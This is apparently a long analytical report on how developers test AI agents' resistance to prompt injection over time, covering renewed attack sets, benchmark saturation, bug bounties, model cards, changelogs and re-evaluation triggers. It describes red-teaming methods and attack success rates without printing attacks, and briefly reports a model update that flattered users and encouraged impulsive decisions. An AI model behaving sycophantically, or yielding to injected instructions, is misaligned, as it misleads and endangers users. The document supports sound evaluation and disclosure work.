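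There are several reasons to doubt that attack sets wear out as slowly as ImageNet. The browser test has hundreds of times fewer items, so chance affects each comparison more. Attackers also abandon methods that stop working, whereas photographs don't change as image recognition improves. And ImageNet researchers didn't add mistakes on the test set to their training data, while a hardening loop deliberately trains on successful attacks. Even if the developer withholds the test attacks, similar attacks may enter the training data.

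A developer could repeat the ImageNet experiment for attacks by hiring new red-teamers, giving them the original instructions and target model, and having them build a second set. If newer models do about as well on the second set as on the first, the first has lost little of its value as a test. This would work only while the original target model is still available, which is another reason to keep old snapshots.

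### Anthropic's browser test

Anthropic has renewed its test of browser agents several times, so its published results show both the benefits and the difficulties of renewal. The first version, which accompanied Opus 4.5 in November 2025, used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined known injection techniques. The attacker had 100 attempts at each environment (a set of web pages with a task). Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. It cautioned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

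The test soon had little left to measure because its attacks rarely succeeded against later models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, records one success in 148 (0.68%) without safeguards on an earlier browser set. The attack success rate for Opus 4.8 was also close to zero on the old test.

For the May 2026 release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic therefore had professional red-teamers look for new attacks in more complex web environments, using Opus 4.7 as their target. It selected 129 environments, kept them out of training, and made ten attempts at each. These are the results without safeguards and with thinking turned on:

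| Model | Successful attempts | Environments broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 19 of 129 |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 101 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

Nearly a third of attacks against Opus 4.8 succeeded on the new set, compared with almost none on the old one. Attacks also succeeded about five times as often against Mythos 5 as against its predecessor, Mythos Preview, although the two models had previously looked equally strong. Anthropic nevertheless described the Mythos models in the same card as its most resilient to prompt injection.

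The fall from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 is too large for selection alone to explain. The number of broken environments fell from 81 (63%) to 11 (8.5%). If Anthropic had picked the luckiest of 20 candidates as weak as Opus 4.8, that share would have fallen by about eight percentage points, not 54. Opus 5 therefore resists these attacks much better. It is less clear whether it resists other browser attacks equally well, because its training may have included injections similar to those in the test.

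Anthropic's tests with safeguards involved a subtler kind of reuse. After Mythos 5 failed in 25 of the 129 environments with its existing safeguards, Anthropic updated them and tested again on the same environments, where no attack succeeded. This shows that Anthropic fixed the weaknesses the test had found, but the environments were no longer an independent check on the fix. Anthropic then reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards, so the new test had stopped distinguishing between the best protected systems within two months of being introduced.

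In September 2026, the set had 110 environments instead of 129, and Opus 5's rate without browser safeguards was 2.09% instead of 3.70%. The lower rate doesn't show that Opus 5 improved, because the test had changed, and not only in its number of environments. Mythos 5 had failed in 71 of the 129 environments, so if the smaller set is a subset of the larger one, Mythos 5 had failed in at least 52 of the remaining 110. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, failed in 18 of them.

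One known difference is that the September tests let the system fall back to another model when a classifier flagged a request. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 20 worked on the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The fallback can't explain why Fable 5 did so much better than Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 is weak on this test. A developer that changes an evaluation set and the system configuration in the same release should run at least one model in both configurations on both sets, so that readers can separate the effects.

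### Which model the attacks came from

A set of successful attacks is biased against the model on which testers found them. Suppose models A and B are equally robust, each failing on 10% of all possible attacks, and half of the attacks that work on A also work on B. If testers collect 100 attacks that work on A and run them on both models, A fails 100 times and B about 50. B looks twice as robust, but if the testers had collected the attacks on B, A would have looked twice as robust.

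The browser environments have this bias because the red-teamers attacked Opus 4.7. The drop from 40.0% for Opus 4.7 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 could therefore come entirely from attacks that didn't transfer to the newer model. That would also explain why the browser test was the only one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests in which Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, or Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, is fairer, because the red-teamers targeted none of them. Some bias may remain, because a model closely related to Opus 4.7 probably shares more of its weaknesses than a distantly related one does. The scores may therefore partly measure how similar each model is to Opus 4.7.

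Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark reduces the problem by taking attacks made against several companies' models and selecting the attacks that transfer well between them. The targeted models still tend to do worse. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic warned that results for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro weren't comparable with the others because both had been targets in the contest that supplied the attacks. By September, Anthropic had stopped reporting scores for targeted models.

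This makes comparisons among the remaining models fairer but shortens the historical record, because a model tends to disappear from the benchmark once a contest has targeted it. It would help to keep one older model out of the contests and run it on every new edition of the benchmark.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the best possible result that chance and minor details of the setup outweigh the differences between them. Anthropic had this problem with Agent Red Teaming (ART), the older Gray Swan benchmark of 19 tool-use scenarios. With a single attempt, the chance of a successful attack was 0.1% for Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. With 100 attempts, it was 9.6%, 6.1% and 4.8%, respectively.

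On these figures, Mythos 5 was safer than Mythos Preview by 1.3 percentage points. Each of the 19 scenarios is worth 5.3 points, so the gap is about a quarter of one scenario. In the browser environments, Mythos 5 was much weaker than Mythos Preview. The two tests cover different activities, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone who relied on ART alone would have missed the weakness in the browser environments.

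Saturation depends on the models as well as the test. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that attacks from ART succeeded against some Gemini models up to 75.6% of the time within 100 attempts, so the benchmark could still measure progress in those models after it had stopped being useful for Claude.

Outdated attacks may also explain some of the low rates. Anthropic noted that the ART attacks and scenarios came from the time of earlier models and were now relatively simple.

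Anthropic handled the replacement of ART fairly well, because it gave readers one set of models with scores on both the old and new benchmarks. In the Sonnet 5 card, it announced that it was phasing out ART, and it reported results on both ART and the IPI benchmark, which covers coding and computer use as well as tool use. It dropped ART with the next release, Opus 5.

The next renewal was harder to interpret. The first IPI edition had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the one Anthropic used in September had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% on the first edition and 4.8% on the second. If every scenario counts equally and the 28 older ones still gave 2.0%, the nine new ones must have averaged about 13.5%. Opus 5 would then have been far weaker against recent attacks than against older ones. The combined figure can't confirm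 this, because the September tests also allowed fallbacks to other models. Separate rates for the old and new scenarios would have been much more informative.

### A scheme for renewing a set

A developer can get most of the benefits of frozen sets by keeping two at a time, one of them public. The public set contains attacks that are safe to release. Outsiders can rerun it and check the developer's scoring, and the developer can run it any number of times. Its scores will soon become too optimistic, so the developer should use them mainly to detect regressions.

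The developer uses the private set to measure resistance for published claims. It keeps the set out of training and runs it only on release candidates, ideally through a third party that reports one score per candidate and doesn't share the details of individual scenarios. Each score makes the set somewhat less useful, so the developer should publish how many candidates it has tested. A score of 3% on the private set is weaker evidence if the version was the best of 40 candidates.

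Each renewal of the private set should keep some of the old scenarios, perhaps a third, and the developer should run at least one old release on the new set. Suppose the previous release fails in 4% of the old scenarios, and the next release fails in 12% of the new ones. The failure rate could have tripled because the system got worse or because the new scenarios are harder. If the previous release fails in 20% of the new scenarios, then the test has become harder and the new release is better than the previous one.

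If a new version improves much more on the shared scenarios than on fresh ones made by the same method, the developer has probably been fitting the system to the shared ones. The comparison requires an earlier version's results on both groups, because one group may be harder than the other.

The developer should decide in advance when to retire a set. Otherwise it could drop a test because the latest version did badly on it, and readers would have no way to tell. Reasonable grounds for retirement are:

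- Some of the scenarios, or close copies of them, have entered training.
- The developer has used the score for more release decisions than it had planned.
- The leading versions fail so rarely that the set can no longer tell them apart.
- A new attacker succeeds far more often than the stored attacks in the same scenarios.

Under the last of these, Anthropic would have retired the old coding attacker after September's results, and it plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding benchmark from now on. The developer should report results on both the old set and its replacement for one release. The retired attacks can then join the regression suite, where familiarity with them does less harm because the developer is only checking whether they still fail.

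### Testing an old version on later attacks

A renewed set shows how the latest version of a system handles recent attacks. To learn how long a safety claim lasts, testers instead need a time-split test, in which they freeze a version and try it on attacks that people discover afterwards.

Antivirus testers have long run "retrospective" tests, in which a laboratory such as AV-Comparatives in Austria stops a product's updates on a chosen date, then exposes it to malicious programs that appeared later. The product can't recognize these programs from a list of known malware, so the test measures how well its general detection methods work on new threats. It doesn't measure customers' full protection, because they continue to receive updates.

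*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed how much the order of events matters when evaluating programs that learn to detect malicious Android apps, using about 129,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. Researchers usually split such a collection into training and test sets at random, so a detector may be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. It has then learned from later apps that would not have been available in real use.

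Their rules require every training app to be older than every test app. The harmless and malicious apps in a test must come from the same period, or a detector could succeed by learning to recognize an app's age. The test must also contain a realistic share of malicious apps, about 10% in their data. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Drebin, a well-known detector, scored 0.91 under a random split but averaged 0.58 when trained on the first year and tested on the following two.

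They summarize the decay by averaging performance over time. If *f*(*k*) is the result in month *k* and the test lasts *N* months, the average is

(1/(*N* − 1)) · Σ (*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1))/2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

The same formula works for an attack success rate. Suppose attacks from the four months after a version's release succeed 2%, 4%, 6% and 12% of the time. The formula gives an average of 5.7%, but the monthly figures are more useful to a developer. If the developer claimed that the rate would stay below 5%, the claim held for two months, so this version needed replacing before the third.

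Agents pose some difficulties that malware detectors don't. The developer needs the old snapshot with its filters and prompts, and a reliable discovery date for each attack. Attacks written in June usually target June's version, so they may transfer poorly to January's and make it look more robust than it is. To correct for this, some later attackers should work directly on the frozen January version.

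The browser test reverses this order by trying attacks found on an older model against newer ones. The stronger Shade attacker, which Gray Swan introduced after Opus 5's release, came closer to a time-split test. Anthropic had reported that the older attacker broke Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. About two months after that report, the stronger attacker broke it in every scenario. But Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker on those same scenarios, and some requests went to Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't show how fast ordinary attackers would catch up.

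### Live bug bounties

A live bug bounty for prompt injection pays outsiders to find attacks that work on the current model during a limited period, so the attacks are recent and developed against that model. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran their first for the Opus 4.8 release. The one-week contest covered 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browsing, and each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model.

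A second round, for Sonnet 5, had 11 new scenarios and replaced browsing with computer use. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied for the best result, with 0.19% of attacks succeeding against each. The rate was 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Claude models ran without their product protections, while the other companies' models may have had their production safeguards on, so the comparison, if anything, understates Claude's lead.

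The tie suggests that frozen attacks can give a misleading comparison between models. Shade's old coding attacker had succeeded about 23 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. In the bounty's coding scenarios, people succeeded about four times as often against Opus 4.8 (0.41%, compared with 0.10% for Sonnet 5), and in tool use they did better against Sonnet 5. Either the frozen attacks had greatly exaggerated Sonnet 5's advantage, or human attackers found weaknesses in it that Shade's attacker had missed.

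A low attack success rate in a bounty can also be misleading. If every participant eventually broke every scenario but needed 500 attempts for each, the rate would be 0.2%. Organizers should therefore also publish how many scenarios participants broke, how many people tried each one, and how long the first success took.

Opus 4.8 was included in both rounds, so their results can be compared, but only roughly because the rounds share just one model. Bounties take time to organize, so one may not be ready for a release, as happened with Opus 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were left out of the second round because export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw them. A developer that retrains every week can't hold a bounty for every version, so it will need to test most updates on frozen sets and bring in live attackers often enough to find out when those sets have stopped working.

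## Model cards and changelogs

Most customers learn the results of frozen evaluation sets and bounties only from a document that the developer publishes with each release, so a safety claim is only as current as that document.

### From model cards to living documents

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that every released model come with a model card, one or two pages on who built it, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups. The card also identifies the model's version and explains how it differs from earlier ones. One of their sample cards compares two versions of the toxicity detector in Perspective API, the service whose unannounced updates later disrupted the HELM rankings.

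Developers extended this idea into system cards when they began to report on safeguards, tools and outside red-teaming as well as the model. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and one for GPT-4 in 2023. The documents have since become very long. VentureBeat counted 244 pages in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8.

A longer card still describes a single moment, because the developer tests a version, writes up the results and releases it. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2025 when it opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* that, according to the company, system cards give safety metrics "at launch", while the hub lets it share them "on an ongoing basis". Such a page can show readers the latest score, but they also need to know what changed since the previous one.

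Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) designed a document for that purpose in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They designed it for systems that keep learning after release and whose behaviour depends partly on how people use them. A Reward Report records what the designers are optimizing the system for, why they chose that goal, how they measure success, and who has a say in changing it. Its last part sets out how often the designers will revise the report and which events should prompt an earlier revision, and it includes a log of what they have learned since deployment.

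The Reward Report format suits continuous hardening. Suppose a developer starts rewarding an email agent for ignoring instructions in messages, then finds that the agent also ignores requests the user has forwarded to it. A system card might show only a lower attack success rate. A Reward Report would record the new reward, the side effect and what the developer did about it. But rewriting a living document can erase old claims, so the developer has to keep dated copies of earlier versions.

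### What a card ties to a version

In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise specified. The exceptions, in this card and the later one for Opus 4.7, include tests of dangerous capabilities, for which Anthropic often reports the highest score from several snapshots. Reporting the highest score is cautious for dangerous capabilities, but for resistance to attack it would make the released model look more resistant than it is. Developers therefore need to state, next to each result, which snapshot produced it or how they chose among several.

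A result also depends on the safeguards around the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and share one model card. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5 to measure what the public would get, and it noted which one it had used. For Opus 5, Anthropic found that the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, so the better result doesn't apply to customers who use the API without that prompt.

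Some cards also use one product's results as evidence about another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more parallel computing per answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing could matter.

The columns for older models are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 card in July, and both contain scores for GPT-5.5. In the last three rows of this table, the score is the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies in simulated conversations:

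| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.4, both cards | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol, July card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known injections through connectors | 0.998 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mental health | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.937 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

On emotional reliance, Sol's score is better than GPT-5.5's score from July but worse than the one from April. OpenAI warns that such scores "may vary slightly" between cards, but on mental health the share of GPT-5.5's messages that broke the rules went from 1.9% to 18%, which is too large a change to call slight.

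For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 48 scores from the tests of disallowed content, image inputs, long conversations and connectors appear in both cards, and all 48 are identical to three decimal places. OpenAI probably copied the old scores, since new runs would almost certainly have produced small differences. For GPT-5.5, 14 of the 16 corresponding scores changed.

If OpenAI made the conversations harder between April and July, the July table compares GPT-5.4 on the old test with GPT-5.5 and Sol on the new one. One hint of this is that OpenAI describes the conversations in the July card as built around cases that existing models handled badly, but doesn't say so in its April account of the same tests. Alternatively, GPT-5.5 may have changed while keeping the same name. Readers can't tell whether the test or the product changed.

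### Prompt injection disclosures in spring 2026

The differences between companies are larger still. VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection by the end of May 2026:

| Developer | What it tested | Attacks | Headline result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Mostly adaptive, plus a live contest | 31.5% of browser attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
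| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Connectors | Known attacks | A robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 |
| Google (Gemini 3) | Nothing with a published result | None published | A claim of greater resistance, without a figure |
| Meta (Llama's separate safeguards) | Agent tasks from AgentDojo | A public benchmark | Success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% with the safeguards |

Connectors link ChatGPT to a user's other services, such as email and file storage. OpenAI's card gives the same two scores that VentureBeat reported, but its section on prompt injection has only a short description and a table, with no comment on the drop. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, more than eighteenfold. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called the analysis inadequate and argued that 99.8% was too high for a realistic test. He also complained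 that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what it measured.

By July, GPT-5.5's score in the same row was 1.000. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness or changed the test. The July card also introduced stronger attacks through search and function calls (requests that a model makes to outside programs). GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 on these and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, but the cell for GPT-5.5 is blank. In September, OpenAI retired both tests because recent models had saturated them. As a result, nobody outside the company can reconstruct what happened to GPT-5.5's resistance.

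Google's researchers published detailed attack results for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 in the 2025 study of adversarial training, so the missing figure doesn't mean that Google hasn't tested Gemini. But a customer choosing an agent in 2026 needs results for the current model, and the study covers only earlier ones.

OpenAI's 0.963, even when converted to a 3.7% failure rate, can't be meaningfully ranked against Anthropic's 31.5% and 0.5%, because the two companies tested different activities with different kinds of attack. Meta's result measures how much its filters help on a public benchmark, so it isn't comparable with either.

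The rates also have different denominators. Anthropic counted only the browser injections that the model viewed, because models take different routes through a website and may never open the page with the attack. This is a sensible way to measure the model's resistance, but the rate leaves out how often the agent encounters an attack, which also affects the user's risk.

Shade broke 95% of the coding scenarios within 200 attempts when Opus 4.8 ran without thinking or safeguards. With safeguards but still without thinking, no attack succeeded in the browser test. Turning thinking off made the model much easier to attack in coding but harder in the browser. Choosing a different row can make Opus 4.8 look better or worse than GPT-5.5.

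A ranking would also penalize companies for disclosing more results. Anthropic published the highest failure rate of the four partly because it published the most rates, including those from difficult tests. VentureBeat's advice is more useful to buyers than a ranking. It recommends that they find the result for the activity the agent will be used for, treat any activity without a result as untested, and get written confirmation of whether the product includes the safeguards behind a published figure. For example, customers who use Opus 4.8 through the API don't get the safeguards behind the 0.5% figure.

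### Corrections to a card and changes to the system

A changelog is a dated list of changes. Developers keep changelogs for their products, and some system cards now have their own. An entry in a card's changelog may record a change to the document, the measurements or the system itself, and readers can easily confuse the three.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 is a good example because several versions are still available. Anthropic first published it in February 2026 without a changelog. A later copy lists corrections from 6 and 10 February, and a third copy from Anthropic adds entries for 17 February and 6 March. Most of the early entries are editorial, such as giving a benchmark its full name. One lowers a score on an image test from 70.7% to 70.6%.

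Another early entry changes the description of a promise. In the original card, Anthropic said it had committed to writing sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. It later changed this to the narrower "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matches the original commitment. If so, the promise never changed, but someone who saved the first copy would expect reports on more models than Anthropic had promised to cover.

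The later changelog entries revise measurements, with enough detail for a reader to notice that two corrections to scores on the BrowseComp test followed different rules. In March, Anthropic ran a better program for detecting cheating on the test. For the single-agent result, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent result, it flagged 11 answers, removed the leaked solutions and reran those questions. Eight came out correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

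None of these entries records a change to Opus 4.6. A customer can't safely infer from four dated updates in a month that the model changed four times, or from a month without updates that nothing around the model changed.

The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists changes to the system alongside edits to the card's text. On 11 June 2026, two days after release, Anthropic recorded that it had changed a safeguard, which now hands requests for help developing advanced language models to an Opus model. The same list includes a switch to American spelling. The safeguard entry identifies the affected sections and a footnote removed as no longer relevant, but it gives no reason for the change and lists no repeated tests.

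Two weeks later, Anthropic changed its summary of misalignment risk from "low" to "very low". According to the changelog, the edit made the summary consistent with a later section of the same card and was not a new safety judgement.

Other corrections are about which model produced the evidence. A day after publishing its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Opus 4.6. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health scores after finding a misconfigured test, and added that some alignment tests had newer versions, with results in an appendix. The card's changelog also lists new appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and an agent product called dots, so the card is now a collection of documents about several systems.

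OpenAI has also documented a new model as an amendment to an old card. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. A reader who wants the full account has to combine three documents and work out which measures differ. Copies of the same card can also differ. The web version of the GPT-5.5 card includes a note that OpenAI updated it on 24 April with information about API safeguards, but a PDF dated 23 April has no such note.

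Developers could avoid much of this confusion by keeping two logs, one for corrections to the card and one for changes to the system. Each system change entry should link to any results the change affects.

### What a safety entry should contain

A useful entry about a change to the system has six parts:

- the date, with the old and new version identifiers
- the component that changed, such as the weights, a filter or the system prompt
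- the reason for the change
- the tests that the developer reran, and any relevant ones it didn't
- the results that got worse
- the earlier claims that no longer apply

An entry for the invented agent from the start of this account, whose version 4.2 carried out hidden instructions in 18 of 200 scenarios, might read like this:

> On 14 July 2026, version 4.3 replaced version 4.2 for all customers. We retrained the model because attackers were hiding instructions in calendar invitations. The filters and confirmation prompts did not change. We tested both versions on the June scenarios with the same attacker, grader and limit of 15 attempts. Version 4.3 failed in 11 of 200 scenarios and version 4.2 in 18. Version 4.3 fixed 11 of the earlier failures but failed in four scenarios that version 4.2 had withstood. Three of those four involve text returned by a tool. Without an attack, version 4.3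 completed 90% of the tasks, down from 93% for version 4.2. We did not rerun the jailbreak tests. The 9% failure rate we published in June applies only to version 4.2. We withdraw our statement that tool output is the agent's safest source of text.

This is short enough to write for every release, yet a critical reader can use it to question the developer's conclusion. The two versions differ in 15 scenarios, split 11 to four, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The evidence that version 4.3 is better overall is therefore weak. Release notes often contain lines like "Improved resistance to prompt injection", which would have hidden both the weak evidence and the new failures.

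Withdrawing a claim is probably the least familiar of the six parts, but it has precedents. Abraham and Bucknall note that xAI used its Grok 4.1 model card to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

### How rarely providers record changes in behaviour

In their study of nine developers, Abraham and Bucknall found that changelogs are common but that most record little about behaviour:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
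| --- | --- |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of behaviour changes in particular versions | 4 of 9 or 3 of 9 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that software can read automatically | 2 of 9 |
| Chatbot updates included in the changelog for API customers | 1 of 7 with a chatbot |

The second row has two values because one sentence in the paper gives conflicting counts of the developers that document behaviour changes: four of nine in the text and three of nine in the score. On either count, most of the developers don't document these changes. They announce new models and prices much more reliably.

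These counts show whether a developer has a practice, not how consistently the developer follows it. A company that documented one behaviour change and left out twenty could still get the point. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that future studies measure the ratio of deployment changes to documented updates in behaviour. Outsiders don't know how many deployment changes are made to closed models. Monitoring like that done by Chauvin and colleagues could provide a rough estimate, although it can't show whether a detected change affected safety.

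None of the nine developers ties its content policy to a particular model version either. A failure rate may change because the developer revised its policy on which answers count as harmful, so a changelog should record policy revisions along with changes to the grader. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, but not to publish all of it.

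### An update whose tests missed the problem

A changelog can't include a problem that nobody has measured. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

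In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Retraining on attacks could go wrong in the same way, because it also adds new rewards to a system that depends on the old ones. The update itself wasn't a round of hardening against attacks.

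Before release, standard tests showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. If OpenAI had published an entry with the six parts above, the list of results that got worse would have been empty. The testers' doubts would have been the only warning, so an entry should also have room for concerns that the developer can't yet measure.

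OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider letting some users try updates early. It would also treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements looked good. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

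It has kept that promise unevenly. Its notice of the September 2026 fix for image understanding came close to a good entry, but its post on the hardened Atlas agent, published only seven months after the promise, did not.

### Whether changelogs help attackers

Developers can object that a detailed changelog helps attackers. The invented entry reveals that version 4.3 is weaker against instructions in tool output, which would show an attacker with a limited budget where to start. Even an entry about a successful fix can help attackers target other companies' models, or customers who still use the old snapshot.

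Software security has dealt with this problem for decades. Researchers who find a vulnerability usually report it privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install the update. In 2025, Project Zero also began announcing that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. The announcement names the product and the deadline but doesn't explain how the flaw works.

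A developer of AI agents could divide its entries in the same way. On the day of the update, it would publish the date, the component, the tests and the overall results, including the number of regressions. It would name the affected type of attack later, and could keep the exact attack texts private for longer. Customers would know immediately that some protection had weakened, and those with sensitive data could wait to upgrade. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 shows that a company can publish worse attack success rates without publishing the attacks.

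The comparison with software isn't exact. A provider can update a hosted model for everyone at once, so there is less reason to delay publication while users install a fix. Retraining also rarely fixes a vulnerability completely. In Google DeepMind's replay of old injections, 18% still worked on the hardened Gemini. If developers waited until no variant of an attack succeeded, they might never publish anything.

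A disclosure deadline is especially important for regressions, because the developer may have decided to accept them and may have no fix planned. A fixed period, perhaps 90 days, would give the developer time to repair the weakness or warn the customers most at risk. After that, it should disclose the type of attack even if some variants still work. Attackers can find a regression by retrying old injections, but customers without a red team depend on the developer to tell them.

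## Which changes should require a new evaluation, and who answers for them

A changelog can record which tests a developer reran after an update, but someone must first decide which updates need new tests. Requiring a full evaluation for every patch delays urgent fixes, but if patches are exempt, changes that each look too small to matter can add up to a system very different from the one testers evaluated.

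The delay could be long. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests, in its Safety and Security chapter for the most powerful models, at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks. At that pace, an attack would keep working for about four weeks after the developer had a fix, and a developer that retrains weekly would always have about four versions awaiting results.

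### Ten small updates

Suppose a full evaluation finds that 2% of attacks on an agent succeed. The developer promises another full evaluation whenever an update raises that rate by more than one percentage point. Each of the next ten updates raises it by 0.8 points.

| After update | Attack success rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the full evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
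| 1 | 2.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.8 points | 8.0 points |

If the developer compares each version with the previous one, no update crosses the threshold, and the rate grows fivefold without a new evaluation. The second update crosses the threshold if the developer instead compares each version with the last one it fully evaluated.

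The longer comparison is also easier to measure. With 1,000 fresh attacks on each version, chance alone can shift the difference between two versions by about 1.3 points. A rise of eight points would be easy to detect, but a real rise of 0.8 points would be hard to distinguish from no rise.

However, a trigger only leads to an evaluation. If the developer evaluates the second version, accepts its rate of 3.6% and starts counting again from there, updates 4, 6, 8 and 10 will each require an evaluation, but the rate can still reach 10%. To prevent that, the developer also needs a fixed ceiling, such as 4%, which would have stopped the third update.

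Regressions can also add up without changing the overall attack success rate, if each update blocks one more attack but lets through one that was previously blocked. After ten such updates, ten attacks that the evaluated version blocked may work. The developer should compare each new version with the evaluated one attack by attack, and ideally keep the evaluated snapshot to try new attacks on both.

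### Triggers for capability, drift and components

Abraham and Bucknall, who compiled the Silent Updates scorecard, argue that current rules rely on terms such as "material change" without tying them to measurable behaviour. They propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous ability that the system lacked before | Evaluate the system again in full |
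| Drift | A large enough change in behaviour across many prompts, for example in how reliably answers follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing budget per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

This eases the dilemma because a developer could add a filter the same day and disclose it afterwards. A full evaluation would be needed only if the change had a large measured effect.

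The proposal fits continuous hardening less well in two respects. First, its list of components doesn't include the model's weights, so a retrained model that scores the same as before on the benchmarks, safety test and prompts doesn't trigger a new evaluation, even if it has lost resistance to attacks that those tests don't cover. Adding weights to the list would be an easy remedy. Second, a very successful round of hardening would change refusals significantly and so require a full evaluation, which could delay the most useful fixes. The developer could avoid this by releasing an urgent fix after a short regression test and completing the full evaluation by a fixed deadline, with the old version ready to restore.

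Abraham and Bucknall don't say where to set the thresholds. They also don't specify whether to measure change from the previous version or from the last evaluated one, a choice that determined the result in the ten-update example.

Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimize for the reference tests while their systems drift in ways the tests don't measure. Hardening makes this especially likely, because a team that knows which attacks trigger an expensive evaluation has a reason to train against those attacks first. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but expect this only to reduce the problem.

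### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. It doesn't set a timetable for evaluating updates. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the European Commission's guidelines treat a developer's own later fine-tuning as part of the same model's lifecycle. A version retrained against attacks therefore doesn't have to repeat every step as if it were a new model.

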